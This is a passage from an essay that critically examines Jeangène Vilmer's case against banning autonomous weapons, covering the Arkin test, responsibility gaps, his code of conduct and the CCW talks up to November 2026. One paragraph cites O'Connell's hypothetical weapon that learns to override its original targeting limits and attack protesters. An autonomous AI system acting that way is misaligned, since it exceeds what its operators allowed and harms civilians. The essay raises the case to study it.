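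Sparrow then raises much the same objection as Jeangène Vilmer, that perhaps the officer who launches the weapon is the killer and the robot is only a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates does not know whom it will kill either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow therefore adds an argument based on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses, and what counts as disrespect depends partly on shared attitudes. Most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect. He admits this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty.

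The argument is fragile because it would no longer hold if the public got used to the weapons. But the corpse example is also awkward for Jeangène Vilmer, who wrote in 2022 that dignity depends more on a bombing's consequences than on the type of weapon. Consequences do not easily explain why it is wrong to mutilate a body in secret. His 2016 article cites Sparrow's paper in a footnote and calls the deontological position "a belief without reason", but does not discuss Nagel. It was fair of him to ask for a definition in 2014, but by 2016 there was one he needed to address.

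By his own consequentialist reasoning, public outrage also matters, even if it is irrational, because it affects whether people will support or fight an army. He partly accepts this when he lists the failure to win "hearts and minds" among the more reasonable objections. But in the French essay he calls the particular outrage at drone killings largely irrational, since a missile from a piloted aircraft, or from a cruiser 1,500 kilometres away, kills in the same way.

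The American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell takes a stricter view than Sparrow. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she compares autonomous killing to mechanised slaughterhouses, where nobody exercises conscience over the killing once someone has decided that a group of animals will die. She thinks a person must be present when the decision to kill is made, because a machine can imitate compassion but cannot feel it. She adds that even a badly impaired person's decision would respect the victim's dignity more than "any mechanized form of slaughter". The Hiroshima comparison works against this argument, because if a deranged commander's massacre is more respectful than a machine's accurate strike on a soldier, this kind of dignity does little to protect anyone.

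Opponents also cite the Martens Clause, from the preamble to an 1899 Hague convention. The clause places people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" in cases the convention's rules do not cover. Jeangène Vilmer reads it as a reminder that a weapon without its own treaty is still subject to other international norms. He does not think it can prohibit anything by itself, and in 2016 he applied Raymond Aron's phrase "vague and grandiose words" to such language. He complained in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* that the ethics panel in Geneva that year consisted of three lawyers and a political scientist, with no philosopher to discuss what the words meant.

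His reading is persuasive on whether autonomous weapons are already illegal, but campaigners can still cite the public conscience as a reason to negotiate a new rule, as Sparrow does with public revulsion.

### The Arkin test

Jeangène Vilmer thinks the most important objection based on consequences is the legal one, that these weapons could never comply with international humanitarian law. He replies that humans do not fully comply either, or there would be no war crimes, so demanding perfect compliance means demanding infallibility. He prefers what the American ethicist George Lucas calls the Arkin test, under which an army may deploy a robot once it has been shown to respect the laws of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. The law professor Marco Sassòli told the 2014 Geneva meeting that a machine must recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a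 human being would". Jeangène Vilmer suggests showing machines and people the same videos and comparing how well each group identifies the behaviour shown.

He adds that armies might even have a duty to deploy a machine that passed. This follows from the "principle of unnecessary risk", which Lucas takes from the philosopher Bradley Strawser. In an otherwise legal and justified war, commanders must minimise the risks to their own soldiers. If a machine can do a soldier's job just as lawfully, they should send the machine.

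A duty like that needs a trustworthy test, and he does not say who would run it. Under Article 36, the state that wants a weapon reviews it. In 2016 eleven states described their review procedures in Geneva, but the ICRC accepted that the results were confidential and had not insisted on seeing them. An army could therefore announce that its weapon had passed, and outsiders would have no way to check.

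The choice of cases would matter as much as the choice of examiner. Sparrow's examples show how much a video test could miss:

- a man carrying a folded umbrella or a metal tube, which a sensor could mistake for a rifle
- an armed man in a region where men carry weapons as a matter of honour
- a gravely wounded soldier, who may look like one lying in ambush
- a warship so badly damaged that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat

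People often resolve such cases from context. The examiner would also have to choose which humans to compare with the machine. Arkin bases his low opinion of human conduct on how American soldiers behaved in Iraq. A machine that did better than frightened infantry might still do worse than a rested crew with a legal adviser.

Jeangène Vilmer himself says a machine would fail whenever an attack's legality depended on weighing civilian harm against military advantage. It could pass only if commanders had settled that question beforehand, for example by sending it against warships in an empty sea. Sparrow agrees that such settings exist. He thinks sensors can reliably distinguish submarines, combat aircraft, artillery and air defences from civilian objects, and that machines might do this better than people. He concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, which supports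 Jeangène Vilmer's claim that IHL does not rule out the whole category. But Sparrow thinks recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight remains very difficult, even in those settings.

Sparrow also rejects the human benchmark. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by saying that others kill three. Soldiers can obey the law, so it is reasonable to expect them to comply perfectly, even though they seldom do. He thinks commanders who know that a machine will sometimes attack the wrong people can justify using it only if they care about nothing except the total number of civilian deaths.

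That standard is hard to apply consistently, because a general who sends thousands of soldiers into a city can also expect some of them to break the law. Sparrow would presumably answer that each soldier could have acted otherwise. He is right, though, that a low overall error rate cannot show that a particular attack was lawful, because the law requires feasible precautions in every attack. The Arkin test makes more sense as a condition for acquiring a weapon than as a defence of a particular strike.

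Some supporters of the comparison with humans appeal to what civilians prefer. Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, a comparison Jeangène Vilmer had also made. Sparrow extends the argument to autonomous weapons and replies that civilians who must choose between two threats to their lives have not meaningfully consented to either.

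O'Connell objects that the comparison concerns only conduct in battle, while a machine might also start an armed conflict illegally. She imagines a weapon programmed to attack members of ISIS that "learns" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran because the Iranian state labels and treats them as terrorists. But the weapon in her example can learn to override its original limits, and Jeangène Vilmer also thinks armies should not use such a weapon. The example therefore weakens his position only if learning weapons prove harder to confine than he expects.

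In 2016 he called the argument over compliance a deadlock, because the weapons did not exist and neither side could prove anything. That description is now out of date, as Moudden (2026) writes in *Tuer sans décider* that a machine can now take over the decision to kill. This does not show that machines decide as well as soldiers do. Applying the Arkin test would require error rates from real operations for both the machines and soldiers on similar missions, and armies would have to release that data.

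### Emotions

In his 2014 essay, Jeangène Vilmer no longer treats a machine's lack of emotion only as a defect. He sets out the defenders' case that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation would not use excessive force to protect itself. It would not kill out of fear, hatred or revenge, and it would have no reason to hide evidence because it would not fear prosecution. It could also record the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

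But soldiers also feel compassion and a reluctance to kill, which may lead them to disobey. A machine would carry out any order, including one from a commander who wanted revenge, and someone could program it to commit war crimes. He concludes that machines' lack of emotion counts both for and against them, because some emotions cause war crimes and others prevent them.

This is fair, but it doesn't show which effect is larger, and the Arkin test would not measure all of it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. A machine could therefore pass a test of legal compliance and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

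Jeangène Vilmer answers the worry about deliberate misuse by quoting the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that pirates sail the seas and thieves wear swords. He adds that nobody stopped making aircraft because terrorists can hijack them. This is a good reply to risks that every weapon carries. The obedience of autonomous weapons is a more specific problem, because a ruler who orders a massacre has always needed many people to carry it out, and some of them might refuse. In 2012, Jeangène Vilmer had written that it would be naive to see technologies as neutral means, since they also change the ends people pursue.

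### Responsibility

By 2014 he thought responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions would be harder to establish, but not impossible. The state that deployed the weapon could be liable, as could the designer, programmer, manufacturer or commander. In 2022 he compared the problem to an accident that happens on autopilot. Investigators have more layers to examine, from the builder to the user, but they can still assign responsibility.

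Sparrow and the political theorist Heather Roff, who draws on Andreas Matthias's work on learning machines, see a risk of a "responsibility gap". A commander might send a properly tested weapon on a lawful mission, and it might kill civilians for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The commander did not intend or expect the deaths, the programmer was careful, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Nobody could be put on trial, although a soldier who had made the same choice might be.

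The autopilot analogy supports compensation better than it supports criminal guilt. After a crash, an airline or a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody committed a crime. State liability could similarly provide compensation in war, and it is his best answer because it does not depend on proving what any individual intended. But listing possible defendants does not show that a court could convict any of them. In 2012 he had explained why a court probably could not convict the commander, and his 2014 essay does not rebut those reasons, saying only that command responsibility applies "under certain conditions".

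Sparrow helps Jeangène Vilmer's case by conceding that the argument about the responsibility gap is controversial and probably depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one Sparrow uses in his 2016 paper. He thought some weapons then in development had no agency at all, so they would simply transmit their commander's intentions. The gap is therefore widest for weapons that learn and adapt, and Jeangène Vilmer says adaptation is what makes a weapon autonomous.

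O'Connell would close the gap by requiring meaningful human control. She uses Sharkey's strict version, which also requires that the operator be able to notice unexpected changes and abort the attack. Like Sauer, she accepts that this amounts to a ban.

### Precaution and the precedents for a ban

Campaigners often cite the 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines as proof that public pressure can achieve a ban. Jeangène Vilmer replies that mines had already killed civilians on a huge scale, which showed that they violated the principle of distinction. Autonomous weapons had no such record, and he quotes Sassòli's conclusion that "a prohibition cannot be based on IHL".

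In 2012 he had different doubts about the precedent of the mine ban. States banned mines only after decades and several million deaths, and the United States, China and Russia had still not signed. The delay gives reason to doubt that campaigners can win quickly, but it also supports acting before the deaths occur.

The precedent of blinding lasers is harder for him to answer. States banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and he acknowledges in 2014 that this makes a preventive ban unusual but not unique. The precedent does not prove that states should also ban autonomous weapons, but he does not explain why they should not follow it. His 2016 article even says that previously prohibited weapons had existed for decades and that their effects were perfectly known, which overlooks the lasers. He could have pointed out that everyone knew what a blinding laser would do to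 its victims, whereas the effects of an autonomous weapon depend on its software, target and surroundings.

Sparrow thinks it is a mistake to wait for evidence of the weapons' effects. In his view, using them is wrong whatever their effects, so the objection that a ban is premature has little force. This reply depends entirely on his argument about respect.

Jeangène Vilmer also warns that a preventive ban could do harm. States might ignore it, which would weaken the law, and the ban could hold back civilian uses of the same technology. In the French text he adds that a treaty would not bind armed groups and that compliance would be hard to verify. These are real difficulties, but most arms treaties face them. O'Connell replies that a state that ignored a ban would at least be breaking the law. She thinks existing principles already prohibit these weapons, and that an express ban would help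 engineers and buyers learn what the law requires.

Supporters of a ban also appeal to precaution, arguing that states should not develop a technology that may prove dangerous. Jeangène Vilmer replies that IHL has its own rule of precaution, and that if autonomous weapons would spare more civilians, it would be immoral not to use them. Since nobody can yet tell which prediction is right, he concludes that there is not enough reason for a ban.

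The two duties are less evenly matched than he suggests, because a decision to adopt the weapon may be much harder to reverse than a decision to wait. An army that waits can still adopt it later, although people the weapon would have saved may die in the meantime. He described this problem himself in 2012, when he wrote that a technology's risks are hard to judge before anyone uses it and that afterwards it is probably too late to restrict it.

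The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose poll Jeangène Vilmer had accused PAX of misquoting, agrees that the evidence cannot settle the matter. For her, the question is therefore whether governments must prove that the weapons meet humanitarian standards or civil society must prove that they do not. She thinks that past practice in making international rules favours the more cautious side. Jeangène Vilmer's own standards are partly consistent with her view, because they place the burden of proof on governments that want to use a weapon. Article 36 requires a state to review its weapon, and the Arkin test allows deployment only after someone has demonstrated that the machine is good enough. When campaigners want to prohibit a weapon, however, he places the burden on them.

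A moratorium would fit that position better than a permanent ban, because states could lift it if tests went well. In the French version of his essay, Vilmer mentions a moratorium only in a footnote, where he writes that Heyns called for one in 2013. The English version changes this to a call for a ban.

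## His proposed code of conduct and the Geneva negotiations

Instead of a ban, Jeangène Vilmer proposes a short list of rules on when, where and against what an army may use an autonomous weapon. He has published four versions since 2014 and hoped that states would adopt a similar non-binding text in Geneva.

### The rules

The fullest version is in his 2016 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, which sets eight conditions:

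- The army uses the weapon only against things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, and not against objects that become targets through their location, purpose or use.
- It uses the weapon only in certain settings, such as the sea, the air, space or the desert, and never in towns.
- People can switch off the firing function and cancel or halt an attack.
- Commanders limit how long and where the weapon operates.
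- If something unforeseen happens, the weapon stops and consults its commander, on the principle "if in doubt, do not fire".
- The weapon records its actions.
- The people who launch and command it have training in IHL.
- The army uses it only when humans cannot make the decision themselves, for example because they have too little time or have lost communication. He calls this the principle of subsidiarity.

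The 2014 essay already had the rules on targets, settings, doubt and the off-switch. It also suggested ranking targets by priority, an idea he later dropped, and gave the example of an American munition that could recognise both surface-to-air missiles and T-72 tanks but would destroy only the missiles. Subsidiarity first appeared in *Encadrons l'usage des robots tueurs* (2015), his opinion piece in *Le Monde*. The rules on time and place, recording and training appear only in 2016, and by 2022 he had returned to the five rules in the *Le Monde* piece.

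In 2014 he considered the law the first safeguard. He argued that a weapon that could not comply with IHL would never enter service, because a legal review would stop it and no army wants a weapon that kills too many civilians. As evidence of restraint, he noted that Britain had its Brimstone missile modified for Afghanistan so that a human operator would choose the target. But Britain was fighting an insurgency there and needed the population's support. An army fighting for its country's survival might accept more risk to civilians.

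### A warship, a tank and an ambulance

The code seems strongest when the target is an enemy warship in the open ocean. The ship is military by nature and there are no civilians nearby, so attacking it does not require weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Even here, though, the subsidiarity rule would usually forbid the autonomous mode when the communication link works, because a warship is slow enough that an officer usually has time to look at the sensor data and decide. The rule would allow the autonomous mode if jamming or deep water had cut the link.

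Jeangène Vilmer raises two harder cases: a tank in a school playground, and refugees passing close to an anti-aircraft battery. He writes that such a target can stop being a military objective because of its location. Strictly speaking, the tank is still a military objective, but attacking it there might cause excessive civilian harm. Either way, someone has to assess the surroundings. He argues that the machine need not do so, because commanders can control the context in which they deploy it.

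In his 2012 paper, Jeangène Vilmer doubted that limits on where autonomous weapons may attack would work. He considered a "kill box", an area around the target's coordinates outside which the weapon may not attack. He objected that a vehicle could drive out of the box, and that a column of refugees could come near the target after someone enters the coordinates but before the weapon arrives. He also doubted that armies could keep the weapons away from civilians, since guerrilla wars mix civilians and fighters, and he thought it unrealistic to expect manufacturers to limit a weapon's range or firepower. In 2014 he proposed limits on place as his answer to the refugee problem, without explaining why his view had changed.

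The two positions are compatible if the code covers only places that will stay empty for as long as the weapon is active. Much of the ocean meets that condition, but the desert, which Jeangène Vilmer added in 2016, may not. In the Sahel, a French drone crew identified a vehicle that then drove into a town. A short time limit would help, since less can change in ten minutes than in two hours.

The code handles ambulances best. An ambulance is legally protected but can lose that protection, for instance if fighters attack from it, and even people find it hard to judge whether this has happened. Under the code, the weapon never attacks ambulances, because they are not military by nature. Humans deal with the rare ambulance that has become a lawful target, so the army gives up very little. However, the rule still relies on the machine identifying vehicles correctly, and some armies build armoured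 ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers.

The phrase "by nature" comes from a legal definition that applies to objects. Read literally, the code would therefore bar machines from targeting individual people, though Jeangène Vilmer does not draw this conclusion. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended much the same limits on targets, settings, duration and area, together with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. The main difference is that the ICRC wanted the limits to be legally binding. It also wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects.

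### The off-switch and the broken link

Armies want autonomy partly so that a weapon can keep operating when the enemy jams its communications, but a remote off-switch needs those communications. Jeangène Vilmer concedes in a footnote to the 2016 article that a permanent link is "counter-intuitive" for this reason. He resolves this by assuming that these weapons will keep a human on the loop. In 2014 he had suggested that a weapon could still count as unsupervised if nobody was watching it but somebody could stop it. That is coherent, but a person who isn't watching the weapon will seldom know when to stop it.

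The off-switch also fits badly with subsidiarity, which allows the autonomous mode when humans have lost contact or run out of time. Humans who have lost contact can't cancel the attack, and those who are too slow to decide whether to fire are probably also too slow to decide whether to stop, even though the switch still works. The switch is most useful when the link is good and the attack unfolds slowly, but in those conditions the code requires humans to make the decision themselves.

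The rule about doubt has a similar weakness, since a weapon cannot consult its commander when communications are down. It could hold its fire until contact returned, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming. Jeangène Vilmer admits that an enemy could also stage unforeseen situations to paralyse the weapons. He adds, citing Sassòli, that this would not necessarily be perfidy, the offence of faking a protected status, such as surrender, in order to attack.

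In 2012 Jeangène Vilmer considered a cut-off switch much more realistic than the other restrictions, because the army using the weapon would want one. But he pointed out that someone would use the switch only after noticing a problem, when the weapon might already have done damage. A weapon that shut itself down when it lost contact could still fall into the hands of people able to reprogram it.

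Commanders can limit the type of target, the area and the duration before launch, and these limits do not depend on a communications link. It is therefore odd that the 2022 version leaves out the explicit limits on area and duration.

### Swarms and other security risks

In the 2016 article, Jeangène Vilmer calls swarms the most serious security risk. In a swarm, many autonomous weapons coordinate to overwhelm an enemy's defences. When China asked the Geneva meeting how anyone could face tens of thousands of them, Dan Saxon of Leiden University answered, "We cannot." Jeangène Vilmer had written in 2012 that a swarm organises itself without a controller, which makes it relatively unpredictable. He still ranked swarms as the most serious risk in 2022.

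None of his rules addresses how many weapons are used at once. A thousand munitions could each attack only tanks, in an empty desert, for one hour, and keep a record of their actions. Each would comply with the rules on targets, setting and time, but nobody could follow what they were doing together. If a hundred of them encountered unforeseen situations and referred the decisions to their commander, he could not answer them all. An incoming swarm would also leave the defender too little time to decide, so the subsidiarity rule would let the defender use autonomous weapons as well. A limit on how many weapons one commander may launch at once would partly solve this, but Jeangène Vilmer does not propose one.

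The code also has no rule for cases where two autonomous systems react to each other. At the 2016 meeting, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, recalled a September 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a false alarm. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch. Scharre worried that automation could remove this kind of human check and let a crisis escalate.

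Jeangène Vilmer considers most of the other security objections too general. Critics fear that these weapons will make states more willing to use force, but he replies that war would still carry economic and strategic risks. He finds that the warnings about arms races and asymmetry lack a precise scenario. On unpredictability, he quotes the law professor Neha Jain, who said that every human is "a wild card" and that armies accept this whenever they deploy a soldier. The comparison is incomplete because soldiers make different mistakes, whereas every weapon running the same software may make the same mistake at once.

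### Why France chose Geneva

In May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council, France proposed moving the subject to the CCW. It argued that autonomous weapons were meant for armed conflict and so belonged in a forum concerned with IHL. France organised and chaired the first expert meeting in May 2014. Eighty-seven states took part, and by April 2016 the number had risen to 95.

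Jeangène Vilmer thought campaigners wanted to move the discussion to other forums because they knew they had little chance of winning a ban by consensus in Geneva. He believed this explained their interest in non-lethal weapons and police use, which human rights bodies could discuss. In 2016 several states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a draft to describe the CCW as "an appropriate forum" instead of "the appropriate forum". He advised France to stay alert to this "leakage".

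His reading of their tactics is plausible, but it also applies to France, which preferred the forum that suited its position. The human rights argument also has merit in itself, because a weapon built for war can end up with the police, and IHL does not cover ordinary policing.

France told the 2016 meeting that autonomous weapons did not inherently violate international humanitarian law and might in some circumstances comply with it better than humans do. Commanders would still judge the likely presence of civilians and the expected military advantage before deploying one. France therefore considered a preventive ban premature.

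Campaigners counted 14 states in favor of a ban at the end of that meeting, among them Pakistan, Egypt, Mexico, Cuba and the Holy See. Jeangène Vilmer dismissed the number, arguing that none of the 14 could build such weapons or would be able to in the foreseeable future, while the most powerful of the states that could build them opposed a moratorium. His prediction about the 14 was a strong one, since he also expected the technology to spread to more and more countries.

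### Prudence or obstruction

Jeangène Vilmer defended the states that were reluctant to decide on autonomous weapons. He wrote that they sincerely believed it was too early to decide about weapons that did not exist and might do some good. He called this "just prudence" and argued that their reluctance was not just a "Machiavellian maneuver" to develop the weapons in secret during endless talks.

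According to *Diplomatie des armes autonomes*, campaigners told the 2016 meeting that they were no longer fooled by states that cared more about keeping the subject in the CCW, where consensus gave those states some control, than about making progress. Human Rights Watch denounced "five misconceptions" that it said states were using to slow the process.

Jeangène Vilmer did not deny that some delay was tactical. He reported that China insisted on defining autonomy first, and he warned that nuclear powers could use the possible link with nuclear weapons to silence the debate. Russia had said it wanted only a discussion and might withdraw if the process became too formal. In 2022 he called Russia's role almost obstructionist because it was trying to cut the number of meeting days.

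Prudence was a reasonable defence of delay in 2016, but it could not justify delay indefinitely. A state that lacks evidence has reason to postpone a decision, but it also has reason to gather the evidence, and cutting the time for discussion works against that.

### From guiding principles to the November 2026 decision

A formal group of governmental experts began work in 2017. That November, France and Germany proposed a political declaration that humans should keep making the ultimate decisions about lethal force, to be followed later by a code of conduct. This was close to what Jeangène Vilmer had recommended in a paper for the French foreign ministry in July 2014, though a code was such an obvious compromise that other diplomats could have thought of it without him.

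In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons. The principles don't restrict targets or settings. In December 2021 the states failed to agree on anything more substantial.

Part of the debate then moved to New York, where the General Assembly decides by majority vote. In December 2023 it adopted resolution 78/241 with 152 votes in favour, including France's. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Another resolution a year later received 166 votes and arranged consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers the latest vote, in October 2026. Jeangène Vilmer had correctly expected some of the debate to move to another forum, but he thought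 it would be the Human Rights Council. The votes show how many states want rules, but the resolutions are not binding, and supporting one does not mean supporting a ban.

In 2023 the states in Geneva gave the experts a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair then drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

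France's position had changed a good deal by then. In 2024, France and six other European states submitted a two-tier proposal to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. France would give up little under the prohibition, since it considers fully autonomous weapons militarily useless. The second tier covers much of the same ground as Jeangène Vilmer's code.

In October 2026 seven states formally proposed that experts negotiate a protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027. France was not one of the seven, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). But on 22 October it joined 50 states, including Germany and Italy, in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a *Guardian* article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Jeangène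 Vilmer had written only four years earlier that France opposed any approach that was too legal.

The CCW's 128 parties met from 16 to 20 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been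 removed.

In the final text, states are asked to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. A later CCW meeting could still adopt it as a binding protocol, though Løvold expects that further delaying tactics could postpone this.

Critics blamed the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement". Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states that want protection for civilians must now seek it outside the CCW. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the *Guardian* noted that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. It did produce a protocol in 2003, but that protocol covers clearing explosives left behind after a war.

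The night in Geneva supports the campaigners' account of how consensus works. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Russia stopped them by objecting to one verb. What they should do instead is less clear. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter and quicker, but Russia and the United States, two of the states most able to build the weapons, would probably stay out. Supporters hope such a treaty would still stigmatise the weapons and influence states that never signed it.

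### How his forecasts turned out

In 2016 Jeangène Vilmer predicted that the group of experts would not deliver a moratorium. Ten years later there is none.

He also predicted a non-binding "Geneva Document", which he called the "most probable and desirable" outcome. It would be modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, which sets out states' existing legal obligations concerning private military companies and adds good practices. In 2022 he thought the eleven principles showed that such a text was taking shape. But they lack the practical detail that makes the Montreux Document useful, and states have not yet adopted anything closer to it. The instrument that states are now to draft could still fulfil his prediction, because it needs consensus and does not have to be binding.

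His third forecast was wrong. He expected fewer states to be open to a ban as more became able to build the weapons and wanted to keep them. By 2022 he counted about thirty supporters of a ban, roughly twice as many as in 2016. The larger group that now wants binding rules includes France and Germany, which have advanced arms industries. Many of these states would prohibit only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so the choice he described between a total ban and a voluntary code no longer covers the main proposals.

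In 2012, Jeangène Vilmer predicted that states would not negotiate a CCW protocol until use of the weapons had shown whether they cause more or less suffering than soldiers do. The prediction has held so far, as there is still no protocol, but his reason does not explain the outcome in November 2026, when most states were ready to negotiate without waiting for that answer.
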